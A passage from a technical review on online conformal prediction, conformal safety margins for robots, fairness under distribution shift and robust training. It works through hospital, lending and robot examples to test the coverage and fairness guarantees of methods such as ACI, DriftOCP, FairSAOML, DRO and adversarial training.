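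ACI also requires each outcome to be available before the next prediction. But a hospital, for example, learns the length of a stay only at discharge. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes among the open problems.

### What long-run coverage does not promise

A method can reach its coverage target without using the data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one such method, the "Trivial Predictor", as a baseline. For a 90 per cent target, it gives nine infinite ranges and one empty range in every ten, so its coverage is exactly 90 per cent at the end of each cycle, but the ranges are no use to a doctor. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* observes that researchers usually prove coverage but measure the size of the ranges only in experiments.

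Long-run coverage also allows misses to cluster, just as cumulative violation allows good periods to offset bad ones. Starting from 0.1, α(t) becomes negative only after 23 misses in a row. The run can be longer after a calm period. If the errors halve for a few months, the correct level rises to about 0.41, and ACI moves towards it. When the errors suddenly grow again, up to 92 ranges in a row could miss before ACI produces an infinite one, which cannot miss. The long-run bound would still hold, because the calm period had fewer misses than the target.

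The bound also doesn't limit how the misses are distributed among patients. If the sickest tenth of patients have the least predictable stays, coverage can be 90 per cent overall but zero for that tenth.

ACI's tight control makes its coverage less accurate even on stable data. An ideal range with exactly a 10 per cent chance of missing would produce about 1,000 misses among 10,000 patients, with a standard deviation of 30. ACI never allows more than 21 excess misses, so it sometimes has to widen ranges that were already correct. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They require the average miss rate to stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence of T steps, then add up the gap between coverage and target at each step on stable data. For β up to 1/2, the best possible total grows as √T, the same rate as for split conformal prediction.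 For β above 1/2, it grows at least as fast as T^β. ACI with a constant step size corresponds to β = 1, so its total error grows in proportion to T.

The algorithm that achieves the best rate uses ordinary split conformal ranges until one more miss would break the constraint, and then gives an infinite range. When one more hit would break it, the algorithm gives an empty range, only to balance the count. ACI with shrinking steps does worse under the same constraint, with total error growing as T^(3/4) at β = 1/2. These results apply to stable data, and Gui and colleagues leave the case of drifting data open.

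### Adapting the step size and the old errors

A larger γ makes ACI react faster but also makes the ranges less stable. In theory, γ should grow with the square root of the typical change in the correct level from one step to the next, but nobody knows the size of that change in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) therefore introduces DtACI, which runs several copies of ACI with different values of γ. At each step, DtACI picks one copy at random, with a higher chance of picking those that have done well recently. An earlier method, AgACI, gives old and recent performance similar weight, so it can react slowly when an abrupt change follows a calm period.

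DtACI scores each copy by its pinball loss, which depends on the distance between the copy's working level and the level that would have just covered the outcome. For a 90 per cent target, each unit of distance adds 0.9 to the loss if the range was too narrow and 0.1 if it was too wide. The original ACI update is a gradient step on this loss.

Changing the step size leaves the calibration errors as they are, and many of these may come from a model that the hospital has since replaced. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute them whenever a new outcome arrives. For each recent case, they ask how large the error would be if the current model had been trained without that case. Retraining the model for every case would take far too long, but for some kinds of regression a formula gives the answer:

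error without case i = (yᵢ − current prediction for i) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

Sᵢᵢ measures how strongly case i influences its own prediction. If a model misses a case by 2 days and Sᵢᵢ is 0.5, it would miss that case by 4 days if trained without it.

Jun and Ohn simulated two kinds of data whose relationship between features and outcome changed abruptly after 250 steps. The target was 90 per cent, and both versions below used ACI with the same regression method:

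| Simulated data | Old errors | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Kept | 95.5% | 4.132 |
| Linear | Recomputed | 90.5% | 2.887 |
| Non-linear | Kept | 93.7% | 2.629 |
| Non-linear | Recomputed | 90.3% | 2.134 |

The ranges were 30 per cent narrower on the linear data and 19 per cent narrower on the non-linear data. Part of this narrowing comes from removing excess coverage, which probably arose because large errors from just after the change stayed in the calibration set. Jun and Ohn also tried four other rules for adjusting α(t), including DtACI and AgACI. On the linear data, the average width was between 3.755 and 4.163 with the old errors and between 2.722 and 3.039 with recomputed ones, so updating the errors mattered more than the choice of rule. The method only works with models for which such a formula exists, and its proven guarantee is still limited to long-run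 coverage.

### Regret and coverage

Low regret doesn't guarantee coverage, as Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025) show in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*. However, a learner with low regret can't ignore the data, and *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) shows that requiring low regret rules out a method that alternates between the widest and narrowest ranges.

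In one example, the target coverage is 50 per cent, and the scores to be covered alternate between 0.5 and 1. An algorithm alternates between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, so it is always 0.1 too low and never covers a score, but its pinball loss is only 0.05 per step. A fixed threshold of 0.75 is off by 0.25 each time and has a loss of 0.125 per step. No other fixed threshold does better, so the algorithm has no regret despite its zero coverage.

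Ramalingam and colleagues therefore use swap regret, which measures how much the algorithm could have reduced its loss by replacing each threshold with another on all the steps where it used that threshold. In the example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would have reduced the loss to zero, so the swap regret is high. If the scores are spread out smoothly enough, low swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage among the steps with each threshold. The Trivial Predictor doesn't have correct coverage in this sense, because it covers the outcome every time it gives an infinite range and never when it gives an empty one.

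In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) measure the gap between actual and target coverage at each step and add up the sizes of the gaps, so coverage above the target doesn't cancel coverage below it. For the Trivial Predictor, the average gap is 18 percentage points. Their algorithm, DriftOCP, keeps a fixed threshold for a while and checks whether recent misses are too frequent or too rare to be chance. It checks windows with many different starting points, because too many misses in one stretch could offset too few in another. When it detects a change, it restarts calibration.

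If the distribution changes abruptly N times, DriftOCP's total gap grows roughly as √((N + 1)T). Under gradual drift, with a total variation of V in the distribution of scores, it grows roughly as √T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3). No algorithm that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. These results are stronger than ACI's bound, but they assume that cases are independent, which is doubtful during an outbreak. The constants are also large. With the detection threshold in the theorem, a window would need more than 8,000 patients to detect a fall in coverage from 90 to 59 per cent.

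### From prediction ranges to safety margins

A robot in a crowd can use a conformal range as a safety margin. Its software predicts where each person will be at the next step, and the score is the largest distance between a predicted and an actual position. If q is 0.6 metres, the planner keeps the robot at least 0.6 metres from every predicted position, plus an allowance for the size of the bodies. In reinforcement learning, a shield can apply the same margin to the actions that the learner proposes. As long as the robot respects the margin, it can only collide with someone who was outside the predicted area, so

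number of steps with a collision ≤ number of misses

Any bound on misses therefore also bounds collisions. Split conformal prediction would limit the probability of a collision at each step, but only if the data in use are exchangeable with the calibration data, which is unlikely once people react to the robot. ACI's bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, including those in which people react, so it still applies when the robot acts on its predictions. But it limits only how often collisions happen over a long run.

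Suppose the target miss rate is 1 per cent, α(1) is 0.01 and γ is 0.005. ACI then allows at most 3 excess misses. At ten steps per second, an hour has 36,000 steps, and up to 363 of them could involve a collision without breaking the guarantee. If the robot passes close to someone in only 360 steps, all of them could be collisions. Actual performance should be far better, since many misses do no harm, but the proof does not show this.

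When a system uses its predicted ranges to choose actions, the misses can also concentrate in the cases it acts on. Suppose the hospital's software predicts a range for the severity of each patient's reaction to the strong dose, and the hospital gives that dose only to the 20 patients in 100 whose range ends below a danger level. This rule tends to select patients whose risk the software has underestimated. If 10 of the 100 ranges miss, then in the worst case all 10 are among the 20, and half of the treated patients have a dangerous reaction. The hospital can't check the other 80 ranges, because those patients never receive the strong dose.

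ACI's proof depends on the infinite ranges, but a robot can't keep an infinite distance from people. It can stop, although someone may still walk into it. If engineers cap the margin at a finite value that real errors can exceed, misses remain possible when α(t) is negative. α(t) can then keep falling, and the bound no longer holds.

This problem occurred in the experiments of *CoCoNav* (2026), which tested robot navigation among eight pedestrians. After a distribution shift, the margins of an adaptive conformal method repeatedly became infinite. Two methods with bounded margins completed every run. CoCoNav's planner relaxes the safety constraint to find a plan and then verifies that plan. Relaxing the constraint without verifying the plan was fast, at 26.75 seconds per run, but left the smallest clearance, 0.52 metres.

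Margins fitted in advance have a different weakness. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate the margin during operation. Its robot fell slightly short of the specified 99 per cent safety level, which the paper attributes to errors in that network. The paper also says performance is likely to suffer under distribution shift, because the network, the margins it learns from and the model of human behaviour all depend on data collected beforehand.

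Calibration can be useful even without a guarantee for each step, as it was in Tomashevskiy's simulated merging task. But the bound on collisions does not apply when the margin is infinite or no path satisfies it, so the planner still needs a fallback for those cases.

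## Does a fairness guarantee survive when the population changes?

A fairness guarantee can survive a change in the population only if the chosen fairness measure doesn't depend on the part of the distribution that changes. Otherwise, a model can become unfair even if nobody alters it.

### One rule, three shifts

Suppose the hospital's software recommends the strong dose to every patient with a high fever. At training time, groups A and B each have 100 patients, of whom 40 have a high fever. In each group, 24 of these 40 need the strong dose (60 per cent), and so do 6 of the other 60 (10 per cent). The rule satisfies demographic parity, because 40 patients in each group get the strong dose. It also satisfies equal opportunity, because 24 of the 30 patients who need the dose in each group get it.

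Group A then stays the same, while group B changes in one of three ways. Under covariate shift, 60 patients have a high fever, but the strong dose is still needed by 60 per cent of patients with a high fever and 10 per cent of those without. Under label shift, 65 patients need the strong dose, but high fever still affects 80 per cent of those who need it and 23 per cent of the others. Under concept shift, a new strain makes people seriously ill without a fever, so the share of patients without a high fever who need the strong dose rises from 10 to 40 per cent.

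| Group B | Get the strong dose | Need it | Need it and get it | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 40 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 60 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Label shift | 60 | 65 | 52 | 80% |
| Concept shift | 40 | 48 | 24 | 50% |

Covariate shift breaks both demographic parity and equal opportunity, label shift breaks only demographic parity, and concept shift breaks only equal opportunity. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves in general that under label shift within groups, each group's error rates stay the same, so equalized odds transfers exactly, while other criteria can drift.

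A hospital that monitors only how often each group gets the strong dose would miss the concept shift, which does the most harm here. It also couldn't tell covariate shift from label shift, because 60 patients have a high fever in both cases. To check equal opportunity, it has to find out who needed the dose.

### How far the gap can grow

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) sets a limit on how far each group's distribution can move and derives the largest fairness gap possible within those limits. Someone has to supply the limits, as with the variation budget.

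For label shift, the limit B applies to the change in the share of each group that needs the treatment. If this share is Q, the group's recommendation rate is Q × TPR + (1 − Q) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the recommendation rates among patients who need the dose and those who don't. Label shift changes only Q, so for two groups

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + B_A |TPR_A − FPR_A| + B_B |TPR_B − FPR_B|

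In the example, Q rises by 0.35 in group B and TPR − FPR is 0.57, so the bound is 0.20, which equals the gap in the table. If need rose by 35 points in both groups, the real gap would stay at zero but the bound would be 0.40, because it doesn't account for the direction of each change.

The more accurate a classifier is, the larger the difference between its TPR and FPR, and the more its parity gap can grow. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness transfer. But a perfect classifier recommends treatment for exactly the people who need it, so its recommendation rate in each group equals the share of that group who need treatment. Where groups' needs differ, this is a reason to doubt demographic parity as a goal rather than to want a less accurate classifier.

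For covariate shift, the bound is

new parity gap ≤ old parity gap + Σ_g √( β_g (1 − β_g) × Var(ω_g) )

Here β_g is group g's recommendation rate at training, and ω_g(x) is the new frequency of features x in that group divided by their old frequency. A type of patient that becomes twice as common has an ω of 2. The variance of ω is over the old population. In the example, ω is 1.5 for patients with a high fever and 0.67 for the others, so the variance is 0.167. Since β(1 − β) is 0.24, the bound is again 0.20.

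The bound is this tight only because the rule uses the one feature that changed. If instead the share of villagers in group B rose from 10 to 50 per cent, and villagers had a high fever as often as everyone else, the recommendations wouldn't change, but the bound would allow a gap of 65 points.

Each bound assumes that only one kind of shift occurs within each group, and Chen and colleagues warn that one can't simply add the two bounds to cover a mixture. Neither bound covers concept shift, where p(y | x) itself changes. Without a limit on that change, the share of need met in group B could fall to zero.

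### Evidence from census and credit data

Chen and colleagues checked their bounds against about 1.6 million records from the American Community Survey, a US census survey. Their classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the groups were women and men. They applied classifiers trained in one state to other states, and classifiers trained on 2014 data to the same state in 2018. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift and changes over time more like label shift, so they used the bound for that type of shift in each case.

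When the population changed over time, the bound was higher than the actual growth of the gap, as an upper bound should be, and within the same order of magnitude. When the population changed from one state to another, the parity bound was useful only for some decision thresholds. An auditor could therefore learn something from such a bound when a model is a few years old, but less when it is used in a new region.

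Two studies from 2026 compare training methods under a change of region. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), the models learned to predict income from 80,000 Californians and then faced 11 states that had played no part in training or tuning. The share of White residents in those states ranged from 68 to 95 per cent. The paper's own method, STABLE, had the smallest worst-state departure from the intended fairness level, with accuracy similar to or better than that of the other methods. Under a constraint on error rates, ordinary training with a fairness constraint and a method that adjusts decisions afterwards both exceeded the intended level of unfairness in every state. (Shifty, a method with high-confidence guarantees, achieved low unfairness on smaller datasets, but on one of them its accuracy was close to that of a coin toss.)

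*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on 20,000 Californians to predict public health insurance coverage and tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. Its method, CNACR, had the most even true positive rates between the sexes in every state. Three older fairness methods hardly differed from a plain classifier in any state. Because these methods added little fairness even in California, the test is weak evidence that the change of population made them less fair.

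An auditor can also calculate the worst gap over all populations close to the available data. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) measures closeness by Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the data points would have to move to turn one population into another. In one experiment, it drew 1,000 credit records, trained a classifier and compared the gap in the sample, the worst-case gap and the gap in the full dataset. Over 10,000 repetitions, the worst-case gap was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset, as it should be. But this tests protection against an unrepresentative sample from an unchanged population, which is easier than protection against a real shift.

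If unlabelled data from the new population are available, a model can also learn from its own predictions on them. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) trains a model to give consistent predictions when irrelevant details of a case change. The paper derives a condition that bounds both error and unfairness across an equal mix of old and new cases, so the error rate among the new cases could be twice the bound. The bound also assumes that similar cases in the same group share a label in both populations, which concept shift can violate.

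### Fairness as a long-term constraint

A system that keeps learning can correct its fairness gap after a shift. In online fair learning, data arrive in batches. The learner chooses a model with parameters θ, applies it to the next batch, and then finds out its loss f and its fairness violation

g(θ) = | average score in group A − average score in group B | − ε

where ε is the tolerated gap. The long-term constraint requires a sublinear sum of these violations, like the bounds on cumulative violation in CMDPs.

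Because of the absolute value, a gap that favours group A can't offset one that favours group B. A batch with a gap below ε can still offset violations in other batches, but by at most ε. If ε is 5 points, eight batches with no gap offset one batch with a gap of 45 points.

This measure compares average scores rather than yes-or-no decisions because the mathematics is easier. Suppose the software approves everyone with a positive score. If everyone in group A scores 0.1, while half of group B scores 1 and the other half −0.8, both averages are 0.1. The measured gap is zero, although the software approves all of group A and only half of group B.

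Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning for Changing Environments*, combined such a constraint with a form of regret suited to change. For every interval of τ successive batches, they compare the learner's loss with that of the best fixed model for that interval, and then take the worst case:

max over intervals of [ Σ f(learner) − Σ f(best fixed model for the interval) ]

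An interval that begins at a shift contains only new data, so the learner has to compete with a model suited to the new population. Their algorithm, FairSAOML, works as follows:

1. Keep several "experts", which are versions of the model that restart every 1, 2, 4, 8 or more batches. With 96 batches, there are six.
2. When an expert's next interval begins, activate it with the current shared values of θ and of the dual variable λ.
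3. Let each active expert adjust θ to reduce f + λg, and then adjust λ according to the remaining violation. Experts with short intervals take larger steps.
4. Update the shared θ and λ from the results of all experts, with more weight on those that have done better than the shared model.

Zhao and colleagues call this a bi-level update, because the experts adapt separately before the algorithm combines them. For convex problems, they state that in any interval of τ batches out of T, regret is at most of order √(τ log T) and the fairness violation is at most of order (τT log T)^(1/4).

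FairSAOML was tested on police stops in New York, with Black and non-Black pedestrians as the groups. The data came from three boroughs in turn, with 32 batches from each. A second test used film ratings and simulated a shift by reversing the sign of every feature except gender in the middle third of the data. The six baselines included three fair learners designed for stable environments and two adaptive learners with no fairness constraint.

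FairSAOML didn't always perform best in the first environment, but it adapted better after the environment changed. In its final batches, the lower group's rate of positive predictions was at least 80 per cent of the other group's, a common rule of thumb in employment law. The fair baselines controlled bias at first but lost fairness or accuracy after a shift. Another baseline, which only removed the protected attribute from the data, was the most accurate in the first environment but less fair.

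The results for police stops are hard to interpret because the paper describes the predicted outcome both as whether a pedestrian had a weapon and as whether the police frisked the person. If the model predicts frisks, equal error rates only mean that it imitates police decisions, including any biased ones, equally well for both groups.

It is also doubtful that FairSAOML adapts as its design suggests. Experts with short intervals should gain weight after a shift, because they have no old data, but in the experiments experts with long intervals kept gaining weight instead. *Dynamic Environment Responsive Online Meta-Learning with Fairness Awareness* (Zhao, Mi and colleagues, 2024) found that versions with longer intervals were slightly fairer in the first environment but less fair in the last, where those intervals mixed data from two environments. It also adds a version that doesn't need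 to know the number of batches in advance.

### Separating stable from changing features

Updating the whole model after each shift may be unnecessary if only part of the data has changed. In *Towards Fair Disentangled Online Learning for Changing Environments*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) therefore split each record into a stable part, which should determine the outcome, and a part specific to the environment, and give only the stable part to the classifier. In a hospital, blood values might belong to the stable part, and seasonal differences in how doctors record symptoms to the environment-specific part.

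Their algorithm, FairDolce, learns the split with two neural networks that encode the two parts and a third that rebuilds a record from them. It trains them with three constraints:

- The third network must be able to rebuild a record from its own stable part and the environment part of another record from the same environment.
- If it uses an environment part from a different environment, the classifier must still predict the original outcome. A winter patient rewritten as a summer patient should still need the same dose.
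- The fairness gap must stay within its tolerance.

Each constraint has its own dual variable. FairDolce's regret benchmark can use a different network in each batch to extract the stable part, but it must use the same classifier throughout.

The method assumes that p(y | x) is the same in every environment, which rules out concept shift. If a new strain changes which blood values indicate danger, p(y | x) changes and the assumption fails.

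Zhao and colleagues tested FairDolce on four datasets: rotated images of handwritten digits, New York police stops, crime in Chicago and German credit records. They report that it had the best overall fairness and the highest accuracy, ahead of six baselines including FairSAOML. They attribute its advantage over FairSAOML to the old data that FairSAOML's long-interval experts retain. But the credit test had only six batches and the police test had 15, which left little time to observe long-term behaviour.

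According to the theory, positive violation grows only as √T, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the formula for the gap, as printed, has no absolute value, so a violation counts only when it favours one particular group. Second, the theorem lets the loss function differ between batches but gives the fairness function no time index, so it is unclear whether the bound covers the situation in the table above, where the gap changes although the model doesn't.

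### The people judged too early

A sublinear sum of violations doesn't protect the people whom the system judges before it has adapted. In the concept-shift example, the equal-opportunity gap is 30 points, and about 14 more patients in group B miss the strong dose in each batch than would at the old rate. If the software takes ten batches to adapt, about 144 additional patients miss it. Ignoring the tolerance ε, the violations add up to 300 points. The average violation is 0.3 points over 1,000 batches and 0.03 points over 10,000, but the number of affected patients is the same.

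As with safety costs, the sum can grow sublinearly even when breaches recur. If 100 such shifts occur in 10,000 batches, the sum is only 300, or 3√T, but more than 14,000 patients have missed the dose.

FairSAOML's bound is better in principle because it applies to every interval, including the one just after a shift. But with T = 96 batches, the bound for an interval of τ = 7 batches is about 7.4, even without its constants. If the fairness gap can't exceed 1 in any batch, the bound allows the largest possible gap in all seven. In the police data, where each batch covers ten days, that is 70 days. The printed proof seems to support only a weaker bound of order √τ × T^(1/4), because its last step drops a term that grows with τ. The weaker bound would extend the period to nine batches.

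For demographic parity, some of this harm is avoidable. The gap depends only on the model and the features of the people in a batch, so a bank that collects a month's loan applications can calculate the gap before sending any decisions. To do the same for equal opportunity, the bank would have to know who will repay, and it never finds out for the applicants it rejects.

### When decisions change the population

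The system's own decisions cause some shifts. Suppose a bank would approve 20 of 100 applicants from group B, of whom 18 would repay and 2 would default. A fairness rule then requires the bank to match group A's approval rate, so it approves 30 more, of whom 12 repay and 18 default. If each repayment raises a person's credit score by 1 point and each default lowers it by 2, group B gains 14 points in total without the rule but loses 10 with it. In the next round of applications, group B looks less creditworthy than before.

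Liu, Dean and colleagues showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) that common fairness criteria can harm a group in this way even when lending without them would not. The harm depends on how far approvals expand. If the bank had approved only 10 more applicants and 8 of them had repaid, group B would have gained 18 points instead of 14.

People may also change their behaviour to get a better decision. Chen and colleagues model applicants who try to raise a score that lies just below the approval threshold. Success is almost certain at the threshold and becomes less likely with distance, until it is impossible at a distance m. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the approval rate rises by m/2. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, m is 0.2 in group A, and people in group B can't improve their scores at all. Both groups start with an approval rate of 50 per cent, but group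 A's rises to 60 per cent.

The covariate-shift bound allows a gap of about 18 points here. The paper's formula for this case appears to lack a square root. As printed, it would allow only 3 points, less than the actual gap of 10. Chen and colleagues don't treat the higher scores as cheating, so the people in group A may really have become better borrowers. The policy rewards them for an improvement that group B had no means to make.

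Their other model concerns whether people become qualified at all. It assumes that qualifications spread in a group if qualified people do better there than the rest:

new share qualified = payoff to qualified people / payoff to everyone

If qualified people get an average payoff of 3 and the others get 2, the qualified share rises from 40 to 50 per cent in one group and from 60 to 69 per cent in another. The label-shift bound adds these two increases together, although they partly cancel in the gap between the groups. Chen and colleagues found the bound very accurate when the groups' approval rates moved in opposite directions.

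Both models cover a single round of reactions, while a bank may use the same rule for years. Online learning corrects the rule after each round, but its regret compares the learner with other rules on the data that actually arrived. If the bank's earlier loans damaged group B's credit scores, every rule is evaluated on the damaged scores, so the bank can have low regret even though a different lending policy would have prevented the damage.

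## Does robust training make a model more or less fair?

Robust training can make a model more or less fair, depending on the kind of change it protects against. Training a model to handle changes in the mix of groups tends to help the group with the worst results. Training it to withstand small changes to each input can make it far less accurate on some kinds of cases than on others. Wrong group labels or planted records can also make a model unfair while it still passes its fairness test, so fairness constraints need protection too.

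### Training for the worst-off part of the data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the model. Suppose the hospital's length-of-stay model has a loss of 1 for each of 90 patients in group A and 5 for each of 10 patients in group B. The average loss is 1.4. Lowering every loss in group A by 0.2 reduces this average as much as lowering every loss in group B by 1.8.

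Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a form of robust learning that minimises the average loss under the worst distribution Q within a distance r of the training distribution P. Q can only reweight cases that occur under P, so the worst Q gives extra weight to cases with high losses. One version of DRO minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the share α of cases with the highest losses. If α is 10 per cent, CVaR in the example is 5, which is group B's loss. The model can then lower CVaR only by reducing group B's loss, even though it isn't told who belongs to group B.

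Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proved a bound of this kind for another measure of distance, the chi-square divergence. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the population and

r = (1/α − 1)²

then no group's average loss exceeds the worst-case loss. The hospital therefore needs a lower limit on the size of the smallest group but no group labels. For a group of 10 per cent, r is 81. (The formula is more cautious than necessary, since a distance of 9 is already enough to include any group of that size.)

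The bound is exact if everyone in a group has the same loss, but it can be loose otherwise. Suppose 10 patients in group A have a loss of 6 and the rest have losses low enough to keep the group's average at 1. The worst tenth of cases now comes entirely from group A, so CVaR directs training towards those 10 patients, even though group B's average loss is five times as high.

### How a minority disappears from the data

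Hashimoto and colleagues focused mainly on what happens over time, because people who get poor results may leave and stop supplying data. Their mathematical example works like a clinic choosing one opening time. Group A wants 8:00, group B wants 10:00, and each patient's loss is the squared difference in hours between the opening time and the time they want. If the groups are equally large, opening at 9:00 minimises the average loss and gives everyone a loss of 1. Suppose a share e^(−loss) of patients returns each month, here 37 per cent, and equal numbers of new patients arrive from each group.

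This balance is unstable. If group A is slightly larger one month, the clinic opens slightly earlier, fewer patients from group B return, and the difference between the groups grows by about 10 per cent a month at first. Eventually the clinic opens close to 8:00, and only about 2 per cent of group B's patients return. A clinic that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses would open at 9:00 regardless of the size of each group.

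In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, 1,000 users from each of two groups joined in every round, and users left in proportion to a classifier's error rate. One simple classifier suited both groups, but the best classifier for either group alone was 50 per cent accurate on the other. With average-loss training, accuracy on the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. With distributionally robust optimization (DRO), it stayed at about 80 per cent. Even when the minority made up 1 per cent of the data, accuracy on that group stayed at 75 per cent with DRO.

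Hashimoto and colleagues also prove when a minority's share of users will stay above a chosen level. Suppose users leave in proportion to their error rate, at most 90 per cent of any group stays each round, and 20 per cent of new users belong to the minority. The minority's share then stays above 10 per cent as long as its error rate is at most 20 per cent. They acknowledge that such a condition is hard to check, partly because a company rarely knows how users will react to errors.

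Their user study tested autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 1,000 participants each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 per cent. Both figures fell slightly for the Standard-American English tweets. If these rates persisted and new users arrived steadily, DRO would double the long-run number of minority users by halving the share who leave each round.

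However, the researchers calculated the long-run numbers from survey answers and did not observe anyone leaving. They also assigned tweets to participants regardless of the dialect the participants used themselves. The study is therefore better evidence about text in a dialect than about the people who speak it.

### Hard cases and bad records

DRO cannot distinguish a neglected patient from a data error, since both have high losses. Suppose someone has entered the wrong length of stay for five patients in group A, so each now has a loss of 10. The worst tenth of cases then contains those five patients and only five from group B, and the errors account for two thirds of its total loss. Hashimoto and colleagues raised this problem themselves and left open whether a method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

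Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed that outliers and wrong labels can seriously harm distributionally robust optimization (DRO). They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training cases. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the least accurately predicted of four groups defined by race and sex, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. After they removed the 1,000 cases that an ordinary model fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. When they then flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels, DRO became much worse again, while ordinary training suffered only slightly.

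The label flips are better evidence than the removal of defendants, because a case the model fits badly isn't necessarily an error. Reoffending is hard to predict, and some of the removed defendants may have done something unlikely. This aleatoric uncertainty would mislead DRO even if every record were correct.

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, DORO, discards a share ε of the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. In the hospital, an ε of 5 per cent would remove the five wrong records, so training would focus on group B again. But if all records were correct and group B had only five patients, DORO would discard those five. The user has to choose ε, and Zhai and colleagues say only that it must be at least the true share of outliers. They report that DORO was more accurate and stable than DRO on COMPAS, face photographs and online comments.

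Later work casts doubt on how well this works. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) still describes DRO based on divergences such as chi-square as inherently vulnerable to outliers. A hospital that knows its patients' groups can instead use Group DRO to minimise the worst-group loss. Five wrong records among 90 patients in group A then raise that group's average loss from 1 to 1.5, still far below group B's. A hospital that doesn't know the groups should check some of the highest-loss cases by hand before it trains a model to focus on them. Hashimoto and colleagues themselves considered DRO without group labels unsuitable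 for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the cases it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Training against small changes to the input

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes by minimising

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

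For each training image x, the algorithm first searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss. It usually searches in several small steps along the gradient, a method called projected gradient descent. It then trains the model to classify the changed image correctly. Unlike DRO, it finds a worst case for each image separately and leaves the mix of images unchanged.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, studied the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with equal numbers in each of ten classes. The attack could change each pixel by up to 3 per cent of the brightness range. Standard error is the error rate on unchanged images, and robust error is the error rate under attack. The results, in per cent, were:

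| Class | Standard error, ordinary training | Standard error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (worst) | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car (best) | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

(The figures for cats are slightly lower in the main text, at 32.8 and 82.4 per cent.) With ordinary training, the robust error was 100 per cent in every class.

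Adversarial training widened the gap in standard error between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 points. Under attack, the gap grew from zero to 48.4 points, but it started at zero only because the ordinary model failed on everything. Adversarial training reduced the robust error even for cats, so it improved worst-group loss under attack. On unchanged images, it raised the error for all four classes. The increase in percentage points was largest for cats, but the error rate for cars grew by a slightly larger factor, 3.4 compared with 3.1.

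### Why some classes lose more

Xu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training favours classes whose members resemble each other. They prove this for two normally distributed classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose a blood marker distinguishes viral from bacterial infections, which are equally common. Viral readings have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and bacterial readings have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest errors is −0.34.

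If each reading may be off by up to 1 in the worst direction, the robust threshold has to treat both means as 1 unit closer to zero. It moves to 0.24, further into the bacterial range. The error rates, in per cent, are then:

| Threshold | Viral, exact reading | Bacterial, exact reading | Viral, worst case | Bacterial, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 12.1 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| Robust | 1.3 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 35.2 |

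Robust training reduces the average worst-case error from 25.3 to 23.0 per cent, but only patients with viral infections benefit. Patients with bacterial infections are worse off even when the readings are wrong. This result is worse than the one for cats, where robust training did make the model more robust.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, argue that similarity between classes matters more than spread within a class. The same CIFAR-10 cat images were the hardest class among animals but the easiest among vehicles. Across all ten classes, a class's robust accuracy was related to its average distance from the others but not to its variance. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, had reached a similar view by comparing models. Different architectures had trouble with nearly the same classes, and changing the optimiser or the learning rate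 made little difference. They also found gaps between classes after ordinary training, and adversarial training usually widened them.

Similarity explains the results for cats better, but the two causes can combine. Lee and colleagues' own theorem assumes that one class is more spread out and shows that the gap shrinks as the classes move apart.

### Repairs and their price

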